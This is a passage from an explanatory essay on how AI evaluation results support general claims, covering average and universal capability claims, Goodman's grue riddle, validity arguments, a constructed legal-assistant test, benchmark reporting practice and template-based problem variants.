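# Testing the generalisation claims behind AI evaluation results

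## What does a test result claim about cases nobody tested?

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. An evaluator gives the system a set of problems or situations, records its responses, and judges them by some rule. AI companies publish evaluation results when they release a new model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to decide what the model is good for and whether it is safe to use.

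Each problem or situation in the test is an item, such as an exam question, a user's request, or a simulated office with files and tools. The evaluator combines the judgments on each item into a score. Most published scores are aggregate scores, which give one number for the whole set, usually the share of items the model got right. A benchmark is a fixed set of items and a scoring rule that many groups reuse.

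People usually test a model to learn how it will do on cases they haven't tested. A law firm that tries a model on 200 legal questions, for example, wants to know how it will handle the questions clients bring next year. So a test result usually comes with a generalisation claim, often unstated, about cases outside the test. Every input or situation the claim applies to is a covered case, whether or not anyone tested it, and all the covered cases together make up the task family.

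People often generalise from the items in a test to a much wider family of tasks. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, quotes other AI scholars who complain that companies test their systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding". In the scholars' example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and people conclude that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

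*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) formalises evaluation as an inference problem, in which the evaluator sees finitely many responses and has to infer some property of the model over the whole task family. It defines a capability as any quantity that depends only on how the model responds across that family, so "arithmetic" doesn't name a capability until someone has specified which sums count. Because the definition covers only behaviour, it leaves open whether the model understands anything about numbers.

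### Four things "the model can add" might mean

Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 999 is an example of a task family. There are 1,000 choices for each number, so the family has 1,000,000 ordered pairs (3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count separately). An item is a question such as "What is 478 + 256?", and the judge marks the answer right if it equals 734. Wu and colleagues also use addition as an example, but over all pairs of natural numbers, which no test could exhaust. With the limit of 999, an evaluator could run every case.

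Suppose someone now reports that the model can add. On the weakest reading, this means the model has given a correct answer at least once. One right answer confirms the claim, while refuting it would require seeing the model fail on all million pairs. The claim is nearly useless as a description of the model's arithmetic, but for some dangerous abilities, a single success may be all anyone needs to know about.

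A second reading is an average claim: the model succeeds at a stated rate over a stated distribution of cases, such as 95% of the time when every pair of numbers is equally likely to come up. A single wrong answer doesn't count against this claim, but a success rate too low to be explained by chance does. A rate near 95% on a random sample from that distribution supports the claim, and a larger sample supports it more strongly. The claim has to include the distribution because "95% of sums" has no definite meaning unless we know how often each sum comes up.

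On the strictest reading, the claim is that the model is right in every covered case. This universal claim is easier to refute than to prove. If the model answers 1,133 to 587 + 646, the claim is false, however many other sums it gets right. If the model gets 999,999 pairs right, the claim is still open until someone tests the last one (or finds another kind of argument that covers it). Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recounts how vendors made a universal claim about commercial legal-research tools, advertising them as free of hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported content. The vendors based this claim on the tools' design, which drew on databases of real legal sources. A single fabrication would have refuted it, and when Magesh and colleagues tested two of the leading tools, they found hallucination in more than 17% of queries.

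Most people probably have none of these readings in mind. In ordinary speech, "the model can add" works like "ravens are black", which linguists call a generic. A generic expresses a regularity without specifying how far it extends, and it can be true despite exceptions that nobody has listed. *Generic Generalizations*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that "all of them" and "most of them" can answer the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" can't.

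A generic can be true of almost all cases or very few, so a reader can evidently infer little about the rate from the grammatical form alone. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "insects have six legs", true of almost all insects, with "mosquitoes carry malaria", true of fewer than 1% of mosquitoes. It also takes generic sentences from web pages and Reddit comments and checks which of the words "all", "most" and "some", placed in front, makes the rest of the sentence easiest for a language model to predict. "All" and "most" were each the best fit about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%. Language models may overpredict "all", so the exact shares deserve some caution.

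A generic such as "the model can add" is hard to refute, because a defender can call any wrong sum an exception and nobody has agreed how many exceptions are too many. Psychologists also find that people often accept a sentence with "all" when only the generic is true. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues describe this effect, called generic overgeneralisation, in their review of earlier work. An evaluator who measures a rate and reports it as "the model can add" may therefore, without lying, leave a reader believing that the model adds correctly every time.

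All four readings are complicated by the fact that language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may get 587 + 646 right on one run and wrong on the next. Each pair then has its own probability of error, and even testing all million pairs once wouldn't quite settle the universal claim. Wu and colleagues call the full list of these probabilities the risk profile and the largest of them the worst-case risk. An average claim is about the mean of the risk profile, weighted by how often each case arises, while a universal claim says that the worst-case risk is zero or below a stated limit.

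### Two models with the same score

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model always gives the same answer to the same sum, and that it fails exactly when the sum needs a carry in all three columns. One such sum is 587 + 646. The units add up to 13, and with the carried 1s included, the tens add up to 13 and the hundreds to 12, so every column carries a 1.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so the units column carries in 45% of cases. When the tens or hundreds column receives a 1 from the right, its two digits only need to add up to 9 for it to carry, and 55 of the 100 pairs do. The share of pairs of numbers that carry three times is therefore 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.136125, or 136,125 of the million pairs. The model gets the other 863,875 right and scores 86.4%.

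A second model that also got 136,125 pairs wrong, but with its errors scattered at random over the family, would have the same aggregate score. Both results refute the universal claim over the million pairs, and both support the same average claim when all pairs are equally likely. The two models' scores differ once the mix of sums changes.

| Pairs in use | Model that fails on triple carries | Model with scattered errors |
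|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 pairs | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Both numbers below 500 | 100% | about 86.4% |
| Both numbers 500 or above | 75.25% | about 86.4% |

Two numbers below 500 always add up to less than 1,000, so the hundreds column never carries and the first model never fails. When both numbers are 500 or more, the hundreds column always carries, and the model fails whenever the two lower columns also carry. This happens in 24.75% of cases (0.45 × 0.55).

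So the first model's results support a universal claim about a narrower family of sums, the 863,875 pairs without a triple carry, and someone who knows its weakness can send the rest to a calculator. The second model's results support no such claim about any large, simply described group of sums, though its average score stays fairly stable when the mix of sums changes. A buyer can't tell from a single percentage which of the two models they are getting. Other ways of scoring can distinguish them, such as a strict score, which gives credit for a group of related sums only if the model gets all of them right.

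A model's average score on a benchmark can stay steady while its scores on individual items change considerably. Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers the same 100 items under two conditions. If 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20, the mean doesn't change. He also shows this pattern in data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change in score was under one percentage point, while the median of the average movement per item, in either direction, was nearly seven points. The pairings share items and include related models, so they are far from 32 independent findings.

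### Green, grue and the next case

The addition example is a later version of a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in the mid-twentieth century, when he asked why some general statements gain support from their instances and others don't. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. But finding a man in this room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is one. The two inferences have the same form, so form can't explain the difference.

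Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the green hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, while the grue hypothesis predicts that it will be blue. Under the grue hypothesis, the later emeralds were blue all along, so no emerald has to change colour. Examining more emeralds before *t* does nothing to separate the hypotheses.

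The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but Goodman argued that this doesn't make the word a cheat, because which definitions mention a time depends on the words a speaker starts with. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and otherwise bleen, and would find "green" the contrived word. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if we may properly extend it to new cases. He thought we prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that we have used it in many more past predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) brought the riddle into machine learning and stressed how pessimistic this answer is, since our habits of classification may be an accident of history.

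For a model that adds, the rival hypotheses are "it gives the sum" and "it gives the sum unless there is a triple carry". Suppose an evaluator keeps answers to three digits by testing only pairs that add up to 999 or less. There are 500,500 such pairs, and none has a triple carry. The flawed model would get every one right, so even testing them all would not show whether a model has the flaw. Wu and colleagues show more generally that a model's errors can be concentrated in a small set of cases that the evaluator never tests.

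Goodman's gemmologist can't examine an emerald after *t* until *t* has passed, but an evaluator who thinks of the rival hypothesis can test it now. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. His successes fitted both "Hans can calculate" and "Hans stops tapping when he sees the questioner's face change", so more performances of the usual kind couldn't have shown which was right. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst reported results from cases where the two hypotheses made different predictions. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face.

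The hard part is thinking of the rival description, and Reynolds gives a case where it is easy to miss. A model scores well on a benchmark of legal questions, each supplied with the relevant texts. We may describe its success as "general legal reasoning", as "answering legal questions when the text is supplied", or as recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All of these fit every scored item, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires the model to find the current law, compare authorities and cite them. Another thousand questions with the texts supplied would make the score more precise but would not rule out any of these descriptions.

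We seldom worry about this with people, because "legal reasoning" has a long record of use in predicting what lawyers can do, but that record is about humans. Mitchell warns that tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may fail for a system that works very differently, so the phrase's familiarity is weak evidence that it is the right one to project from a model's score. Reynolds asks evaluators to state the rule they use to extend a result from observed cases to unobserved ones, so that others can look for cases where the rule fails. He doesn't think entrenchment is enough, and he doesn't offer a general solution to Goodman's riddle.

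## How should an evaluator state the general claim?

"The model can add" is hard to check because it leaves out most of what a tester needs to know, such as whether the model has a calculator, whether negative numbers count, and how many wrong answers would make the claim false. An evaluator who settles these details before the test has a claim that other people can check and possibly refute.

### The parts of a claim

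Reynolds asks evaluators to describe what they tested, and what they want to draw a conclusion about, using the same five fields: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A checkable claim also needs a tolerated failure rate and a quantifier, which specifies whether the claim is about every covered case, the average over those cases, or the worst group among them.

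| Part of the claim | What the evaluator has to settle | Example for addition |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which build of the model, with which tools and human checks | One named build, no calculator |
| Covered cases | A rule for deciding whether a case belongs | Ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 |
| Conditions | Wording, settings, number of attempts, scorer | One fixed wording, one attempt per sum |
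| Outcome | What counts as a failure | Any final answer except the exact sum |
| Period | Which dates or versions the claim extends to | Until the developer changes the build |
| Quantifier | Every case, an average, or the worst group | Average, with all pairs equally likely |
| Tolerated failure rate | How much failure the claim allows | At most 1% |

The general claim in the example is that, until the developer changes this build, it gets at most 1% of such sums wrong on average when it has no calculator and is asked once in this wording.

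Evaluators can easily be vague about which system they mean, because people use one name for several things. Reynolds distinguishes four objects: a base model, the same model connected to a legal database, a complete application that also checks citations, and a memo that a lawyer has reviewed. A low error rate for the reviewed memo may be due more to the lawyer than to the model.

The claim needs a rule for which cases it covers, because a label such as "legal tasks" doesn't settle whether a given request belongs. In Reynolds's main example, a request belongs if it is in English, concerns Ontario law, gives the relevant dates and facts, and asks one of two specified questions about employment. The period the claim covers also matters, because vendors update their products. If a vendor won't let a customer freeze a build, or won't explain what an update changed, Reynolds thinks the customer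 should settle for a narrower or conditional claim.

### The same claim in symbols

Wu and colleagues give a formal version of such claims. For them, a task *t* consists of a way of drawing items and a judge. To test a model *f* on the task, the evaluator draws an item, the model produces an output, and the judge turns that output into a result *L*, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The task risk is the expected result:

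μₜ(f) = E[L]

When each result is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that the model fails. The task family *T* contains all the tasks the claim covers. A capability is any function C_T(f) whose value depends only on how the model's results are distributed on each task in *T*.

If *r* is the tolerated failure rate and wₜ is the share of use that falls on task *t*, the two main kinds of claim are:

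Average claim: Σₜ wₜ μₜ(f) ≤ r

Worst-case claim: supₜ μₜ(f) ≤ r

The symbol "sup" stands for the largest risk in the family (or, if an infinite family has no largest one, the smallest number that no risk exceeds). The meaning of the worst-case claim depends on what the evaluator treats as one task. The same formula gives a claim about every sum if each task is a single sum, and about the worst group if each task is a group of sums from which the evaluator draws at random.

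In the addition example, one model fails when all three columns carry and the other makes scattered errors. Both fail on 13.6% of all pairs, so both satisfy an average claim with a tolerance of 15%, but neither satisfies a claim about every pair. Suppose the evaluator divides the pairs into three groups by whether neither, one or both of the numbers are 500 or above. The first model's failure rates are then 0%, 14.85% and 24.75%, so it doesn't satisfy a worst-group claim with the same tolerance. The second model does, because it fails on about 13.6% of pairs in each group. If the evaluator had instead grouped the pairs by how many columns carry, the first model's failure rate in its worst group would be 100%. A worst-group claim therefore has to include the list of groups.

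Wu and colleagues also define a testing procedure as successful if, for every model in the class under study, its estimate falls within a margin ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Both ε and δ are easy to confuse with the tolerated failure rate. A report that uses a figure such as "95%" should make clear whether the model may fail 5% of the time or the procedure may give a misleading estimate at most 5% of the time.

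The definitions assume that the evaluator knows the task family exactly, and Wu and colleagues leave partly specified families to future work. This assumption causes little difficulty for sums up to 999, but for legal research or safe behaviour, specifying what belongs in the family may be the hardest part of the job.

### From a score to a claim

Educational and psychological testers have long had to justify conclusions that go beyond a test score. They use the word validity to mean how well evidence and theory support such a conclusion. In the measurement theorist Kane's argument-based view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores rather than to the test itself. An arithmetic exam might support a conclusion about how a pupil will do on next week's homework but not one about the pupil's talent for mathematics.

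Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this view into a procedure for machine learning. The researcher states the intended inference, lists conditions under which it would follow from the scores, looks for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to fit the evidence. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M(F) of a set of models *F*, together with the assumptions *A*, imply the inference *I*.

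They apply it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to measure progress. Between 2010 and 2015, the reported error rate in its yearly contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. To conclude that models had improved at classifying images in general, a researcher must make three inferences. The first, generalisation, is from the test photographs to new ones of the same kind. The second, extrapolation, is from those to other image benchmarks. The third, conceptualisation, is from benchmarks to the task of image classification itself.

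The evidence for these steps is uneven. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, though their ranking stayed the same. Studies with other image collections also found large drops and stable rankings. The third step is also uncertain, because each photograph has a single official label although roughly 20% of them plausibly deserve several. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the claim from error rates to rankings. They claim that a model that does better on ImageNet will tend to do better on other image benchmarks. This is enough for a researcher who wants to know which methods work better, but a hospital that needs to know how often a model will misread its scans would learn little from a ranking.

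*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) begins by distinguishing claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that an evaluator can measure only indirectly. Success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer the textbook questions, but much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability.

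The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence Salaudeen and colleagues require. They sort the questions under five kinds of validity:

- Content validity: do the items cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do the scores agree with, or predict, an accepted standard?
- Construct validity: do the items measure the intended quality and nothing else?
- External validity: does the result hold in other settings?
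- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the scores?

They also warn against rejecting a benchmark because it can't support the broadest claim someone has based on it. Olympiad scores may be good evidence of ability in textbook algebra even if they are poor evidence of general reasoning.

### Does a capability need a theory?

Wu and colleagues' definition lets an evaluator describe a capability without explaining what produces it. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators who treat a score as evidence of capability already rely on a theory of what being capable means, usually without stating it. For example, an evaluator who reports the average share of right answers implicitly uses classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative.

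Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, instead treats ability as a hidden quantity θ. For a single ability, the most common version gives the probability of a correct answer to question *i* as σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A third family of theories, cognitive diagnostic models, describes ability as a list of separate skills. For instance, answering 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction.

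Jo and Wilson applied these theories, and a fourth in which some skills depend on others, to the answers of seven open-source language models on eight tasks. Each question appeared in several wordings. The theories mostly gave similar rankings of the models but sometimes led to different interpretations of the same answers. One model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. Social reasoning scores also rose markedly when the researchers added world knowledge as a separate skill, because they could then attribute some of the errors to missing knowledge.

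This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' definition, because an evaluator can calculate ability under item response theory from the model's responses once aᵢ and bᵢ are fixed for each question. But the definition doesn't help evaluators choose among the functions it allows. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best, and ask evaluators to state on an "Evaluation Card" what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, which sources of variation they hold fixed, and whether other plausible theories lead to the same conclusion.

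Freiesleben goes further in separate work that Reynolds discusses, arguing that validity arguments aren't enough to give a word like "reasoning" its meaning. He says researchers need a nomological network, a set of predictions about how the capability relates to tasks, internal processes and outside outcomes. Reynolds replies that his method isn't meant to define reasoning. A law firm can measure the defects in its memos whether or not anyone has shown that the model reasons. Even a well-supported theory of reasoning wouldn't show that lawyers catch the application's mistakes.

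Research that Reynolds cites shows how a theory about humans can mislead when applied to AI. Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people, and the scores were related in the expected ways. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). But the models' rankings on the questionnaires didn't match their rankings by behaviour on matching tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. A defender of nomological networks could fairly reply that behaviour belongs in the network, so the study shows a network being used as intended, to expose a false prediction.

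How much theory an evaluator needs probably depends on how far the claim generalises. If the claim is an error rate over cases the evaluator can sample, the evaluator can estimate it from a sample. If the claim covers cases that nobody can sample yet, the evaluator needs some reason to expect the old pattern to continue, such as a theory that has survived attempts to refute it. Jo and Wilson consider the view that benchmarks should simply predict real-world outcomes. They agree that interpretable scores can't replace such predictions, but maintain that an explicit theory would still make clearer what the benchmark predicts.

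### Why two sound results may not join

Kane compares the steps of a validity argument to the spans of a bridge, because the whole inference can fail if one step does. Reynolds points out that the steps must also connect. Different people often produce the evidence about an AI product in separate studies, and someone else combines it later. The combined conclusion may then have no support, even if the two conclusions it draws on are each well supported.

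Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers who review an application's drafts catch 99% of invented citations. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. The application may fail to find a controlling case, one that a court would have to follow, in 20% of requests. If it does, and the lawyers don't run their own search, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both results are true.

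In that example the studies measured different things, and anyone who compared their five fields could see it. Reynolds's second example is harder to spot because all the fields match. In one study, the better a system's benchmark score, the fewer of its drafts are defective. In the other, reviewers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from the same systems on the same requests. Let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final memo. Then:

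P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The first study estimates the last term, the chance of each kind of draft given the score. The formula also needs the chance of each final outcome given both the draft and the score, but the second study estimates that chance given the draft alone. An evaluator can use the second study's estimate if, once the kind of draft is known, the benchmark score doesn't help predict how well review will work.

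A system with a higher benchmark score can still leave more defective memos after review. Suppose two systems write 100 draft memos each. The first has the higher score and produces 10 defective drafts, while the second produces 30. Reviewers catch 36 of the 40, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system suggests that one defective memo remains from the first and three from the second. But the first system's defects may be mostly missing cases, which are hard to notice, and the second's mostly invented citations, which are easy to check. If reviewers caught 6 of the first system's 10 defects and all 30 of the second's, four defective memos would remain from the first and none from the second.

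"Defective draft" was arguably too coarse an outcome, since counting missing cases and invented citations separately would have revealed the problem. Reynolds agrees that this would repair the argument. But an evaluator needs some knowledge of legal work to think of the split, and can only make it afterwards if the original researchers kept the details of each defect.

### A constructed test of a legal assistant

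Reynolds illustrates his method with an imaginary law firm in Ontario. The firm is considering an application that searches its legal database and drafts one-page memos for lawyers to review line by line. It wants to use the application for two kinds of request: whether a clause about ending employment is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should reasonably get. All the results are invented and describe no real product.

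The firm tests 200 requests of each kind, taking only one from any client's file. Before anyone sees the application's output, two lawyers list the controlling cases and statutes for each request. The application then drafts two memos per request, one after an ordinary search and one after testers place similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point it is cited for, or if an authority on the lawyers' list is missing.

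The firm accepts defects in up to 3% of final memos and sets its decision rule in advance. A claim is supported if the 95% upper bound on the true defect rate is below 3% and every citation in the final memos can be traced to a source. It is defeated if the 95% lower bound is above 3% or if any final memo contains a citation that can't be traced to a source. Otherwise, the claim is unresolved.

| Request and search | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Bound on true rate | Citations that lead nowhere | Status |
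|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

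The upper bound is 2.35% because, if the true defect rate were that high, a sample of 200 would contain one defect or none only 5% of the time. Observing one defect is therefore evidence against any higher rate. Two defects in 200 is an observed rate of 1%, but it does not rule out a true rate slightly above 3%. The same two defects in 208 memos would have met the rule. "Unresolved" here means that the firm needs more cases before it can call the result a failure or a sign of robustness.

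Keeping the two kinds of request apart matters because the pooled figure for ordinary searches, 19 defective memos in 400 (4.75%), describes neither kind well. Review also reduces the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 for termination clauses but only from 52 to 18 for reasonable notice, so a firm that measured its reviewers on termination clauses would expect far too much of them on reasonable notice.

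The results generalise only to other termination-clause requests that fit the written rule, with the same frozen application and the same review. The firm has no evidence about a later build because it hasn't tested one. It also doesn't know whether the developer's benchmark predicts defects, because it tested only one application, whose benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests. For this decision, the firm uses its own test as evidence instead of the benchmark.

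Few firms will go to this much trouble, and Reynolds calls the design deliberately demanding rather than a minimum. The calculation treats the memos as independent, which is doubtful when the same lawyers review many of them. A real study would need a method that allows for this. The firm itself has to justify the 3% tolerance by weighing the harm of a bad memo against the cost of the alternatives.

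### How researchers state their claims

Two large reviews describe current practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model reduced them to 522, and 29 specialists selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The specialists then answered a set questionnaire about each paper. When two of them independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the percentages are approximate.

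Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of these definitions were of something contested, such as harmlessness. Less care went into the covered cases. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks randomly sampled any of their items from a defined space of tasks, and 7.0% sampled all of them this way. Another 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

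A benchmark needn't be a random sample to be useful, since a designer may deliberately pick hard or important cases. But without further argument, the average score on hand-picked cases isn't an estimate of the average over the whole task family. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of them can't tell how much of a difference between two models might be due to chance.

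Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, studied how researchers in medicine, law, education and other fields describe their findings. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks. A language model read each title and abstract and classified the conclusion as being about the model tested or about AI as a class. After correcting for the classifying model's errors, they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI as a class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The uncorrected data also suggest that the odds of such a conclusion are rising by about 23% a year.

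The correction relies on 231 papers that the two researchers coded. One of them directed a language model to settle their disagreements. This is weaker than coding by outsiders, but a direct count in those papers gives 53.2%, close to the main estimate. The search missed perhaps 40% of relevant papers, though a sample of the missed papers showed no significant difference in how they framed their conclusions.

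The claims in these abstracts cover a whole class of systems, but the evidence covers only one or a few. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, does badly without reasoning, tools or web search. The conclusion in its abstract is that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the abstract might reasonably believe that much stronger systems fail too. The two researchers didn't rerun any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many of the broad conclusions are false.

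Readers often can't narrow the claim for themselves, because the papers leave out the details. Some models can reason at length before answering, and users can turn this reasoning on or off. Among full papers that tested such models, 21.2% disclosed which setting they used. Only 18.4% of all the full papers gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication, which may affect the measured gap between the tested models and the best ones available. On a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the median gap was 10.45 points across papers, but only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways, so the guessed dates may not explain all of the difference.

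## How are the covered cases listed, grouped and scored?

To test a stated claim, an evaluator needs a set of test cases, a correct answer for each, and a rule for combining the results. Mistakes in any of these can make a sound model look weak. For example, if the answer key is wrong, the test can mark a correct response as a failure, and a single false failure could wrongly refute a universal claim.

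### Listing every case

The most thorough test runs every covered case, as an evaluator could do for the million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. A short program can generate all the pairs and work out the answers. The wording, settings and marking rule stay the same for every pair. The answer key is unlikely to be wrong, but the marking rule might be. If it accepts only "1233" and the model writes "1,233", the test marks a correct answer wrong.

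Some harder problems also have few enough cases to list. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, took problems from American mathematics competitions and replaced some of the numbers with variables. One problem asks for x + y when x and y are positive, y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². They replaced the 4 with *a*, which can be 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36. The answer is then (√a + 1)²(√a + 2), or 36 when *a* is 4. Five questions cover every case of this problem.

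The allowed values of *a* need some care. If *a* were 1/4, then *x* could be 1.5*y* or 0.5*y*, and *x* + *y* would be 5.625 or 0.375. The formula gives only 5.625, so a model that answered 0.375 would be marked wrong despite giving a valid solution.

### Templates and sampled values

Most families are too large to list, so evaluators often sample from them with templates. A template is a problem with replaceable parts, and a variant is one problem made from it. The best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each. The names and numbers vary, but the steps needed to reach the answer should stay the same.

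The values in a template often have to depend on each other. In one problem that Yao and colleagues used, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the question is how far the first has gone when they meet. The template varies the first speed between 10 and 20 and sets the second to 30 minus the first, so the cyclists always meet after an hour and a half. Without this rule, many variants would have awkward fractions as answers and partly test long division.

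Not every problem can be varied in this way, and Yao and colleagues made templates from 86 of their 100 problems. Even a valid template may be a poor test. In one, the task is to find the angle between two lines. The slopes vary but the angle is always 45 degrees, so a model that has memorised "45" passes every variant.

If the evaluator wants to compare variants with the original questions, the difficulty also has to stay the same. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examines the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues published. In the original question, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 14 balls. The template uses a total between 100 and 500 and a number of balls between 85 and 200, so it can't reproduce the original question, and its sums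 are harder.

How much this matters depends on the model. The post uses error rates from a separate addition test to estimate how often a model would get all three calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the estimate is 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. For Llama 3 8B, the estimates are 98.2% and 99.0%.

The problem extends beyond one template. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the 5,000 variants are larger overall than those in the original questions. When they retested 20 models, only 8 showed a statistically significant change in accuracy between originals and variants. For half of those, the size of the numbers could account for the change.

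Whether an arithmetic slip on a large number counts as a false failure depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model solves word problems with totals up to 500, the slip is a real failure. It is a false failure if the claim is that the model can work out which calculations a problem requires, because the model can choose the right calculation and still get the arithmetic wrong.

### Faulty variants

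In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe three faults a rewritten problem can have. The question may be ambiguous or leave out information, its conditions may have no sensible solution (for example, they may imply a negative number of people), or the official answer may be wrong. One method they tested, VarBench, replaces the numbers in a problem and recalculates the answer with a program. Its answers were correct for 95.1% of the variants made from GSM8K, but only 87.4% of those made from MATH, a collection of harder problems.

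An error in a template affects every variant generated from it, so *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, checks each of its 150 templates in several ways. A program generates 500 variants of each template and confirms that every printed calculation follows from its printed numbers. Three experts in the relevant branch of engineering then review the template, and each solves one variant by hand before seeing the official answer. The reviewers also received four deliberately faulty templates without being told which they were, and every expert rejected all four.

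All the templates passed the automated check, but a template can calculate correctly from its numbers and still use the wrong calculation for the problem. Of the 147 that also passed an intermediate screen, a majority of the experts rejected 15 in the first round of review.

Expert review is expensive, so some researchers use a strong model to decide where to look. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, generated 20 variants of each template and reviewed every template on which Claude Opus 4.8 made a mistake. One question asked how much more likely a person is to roll above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, so "25 percentage points" and "twice as likely" are both reasonable answers. The researchers added a phrase asking for percentage points. This kind of review catches faults that make the model's answer differ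 from the key, but it can miss an ambiguous question if the model interprets it the same way as the person who wrote the key.

Formal proof gives a stronger guarantee that the answers are correct. Zhou and colleagues translate each rewritten problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and keep it only if an automated prover finds a valid proof of the answer. Every variant they kept was sound by their criteria. Human reviewers audited 2,400 variants from all the methods and agreed with the automatic verdicts.

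The method produced usable variants for only 59% of the MATH problems, compared with 88% for GSM8K, and its success rate fell as the problems got harder. The resulting test therefore has too many easy problems to represent the original family. A language model also has to judge whether the Lean version means the same as the English one, and no proof covers that step.

### Changes that keep the answer, and changes that flip it

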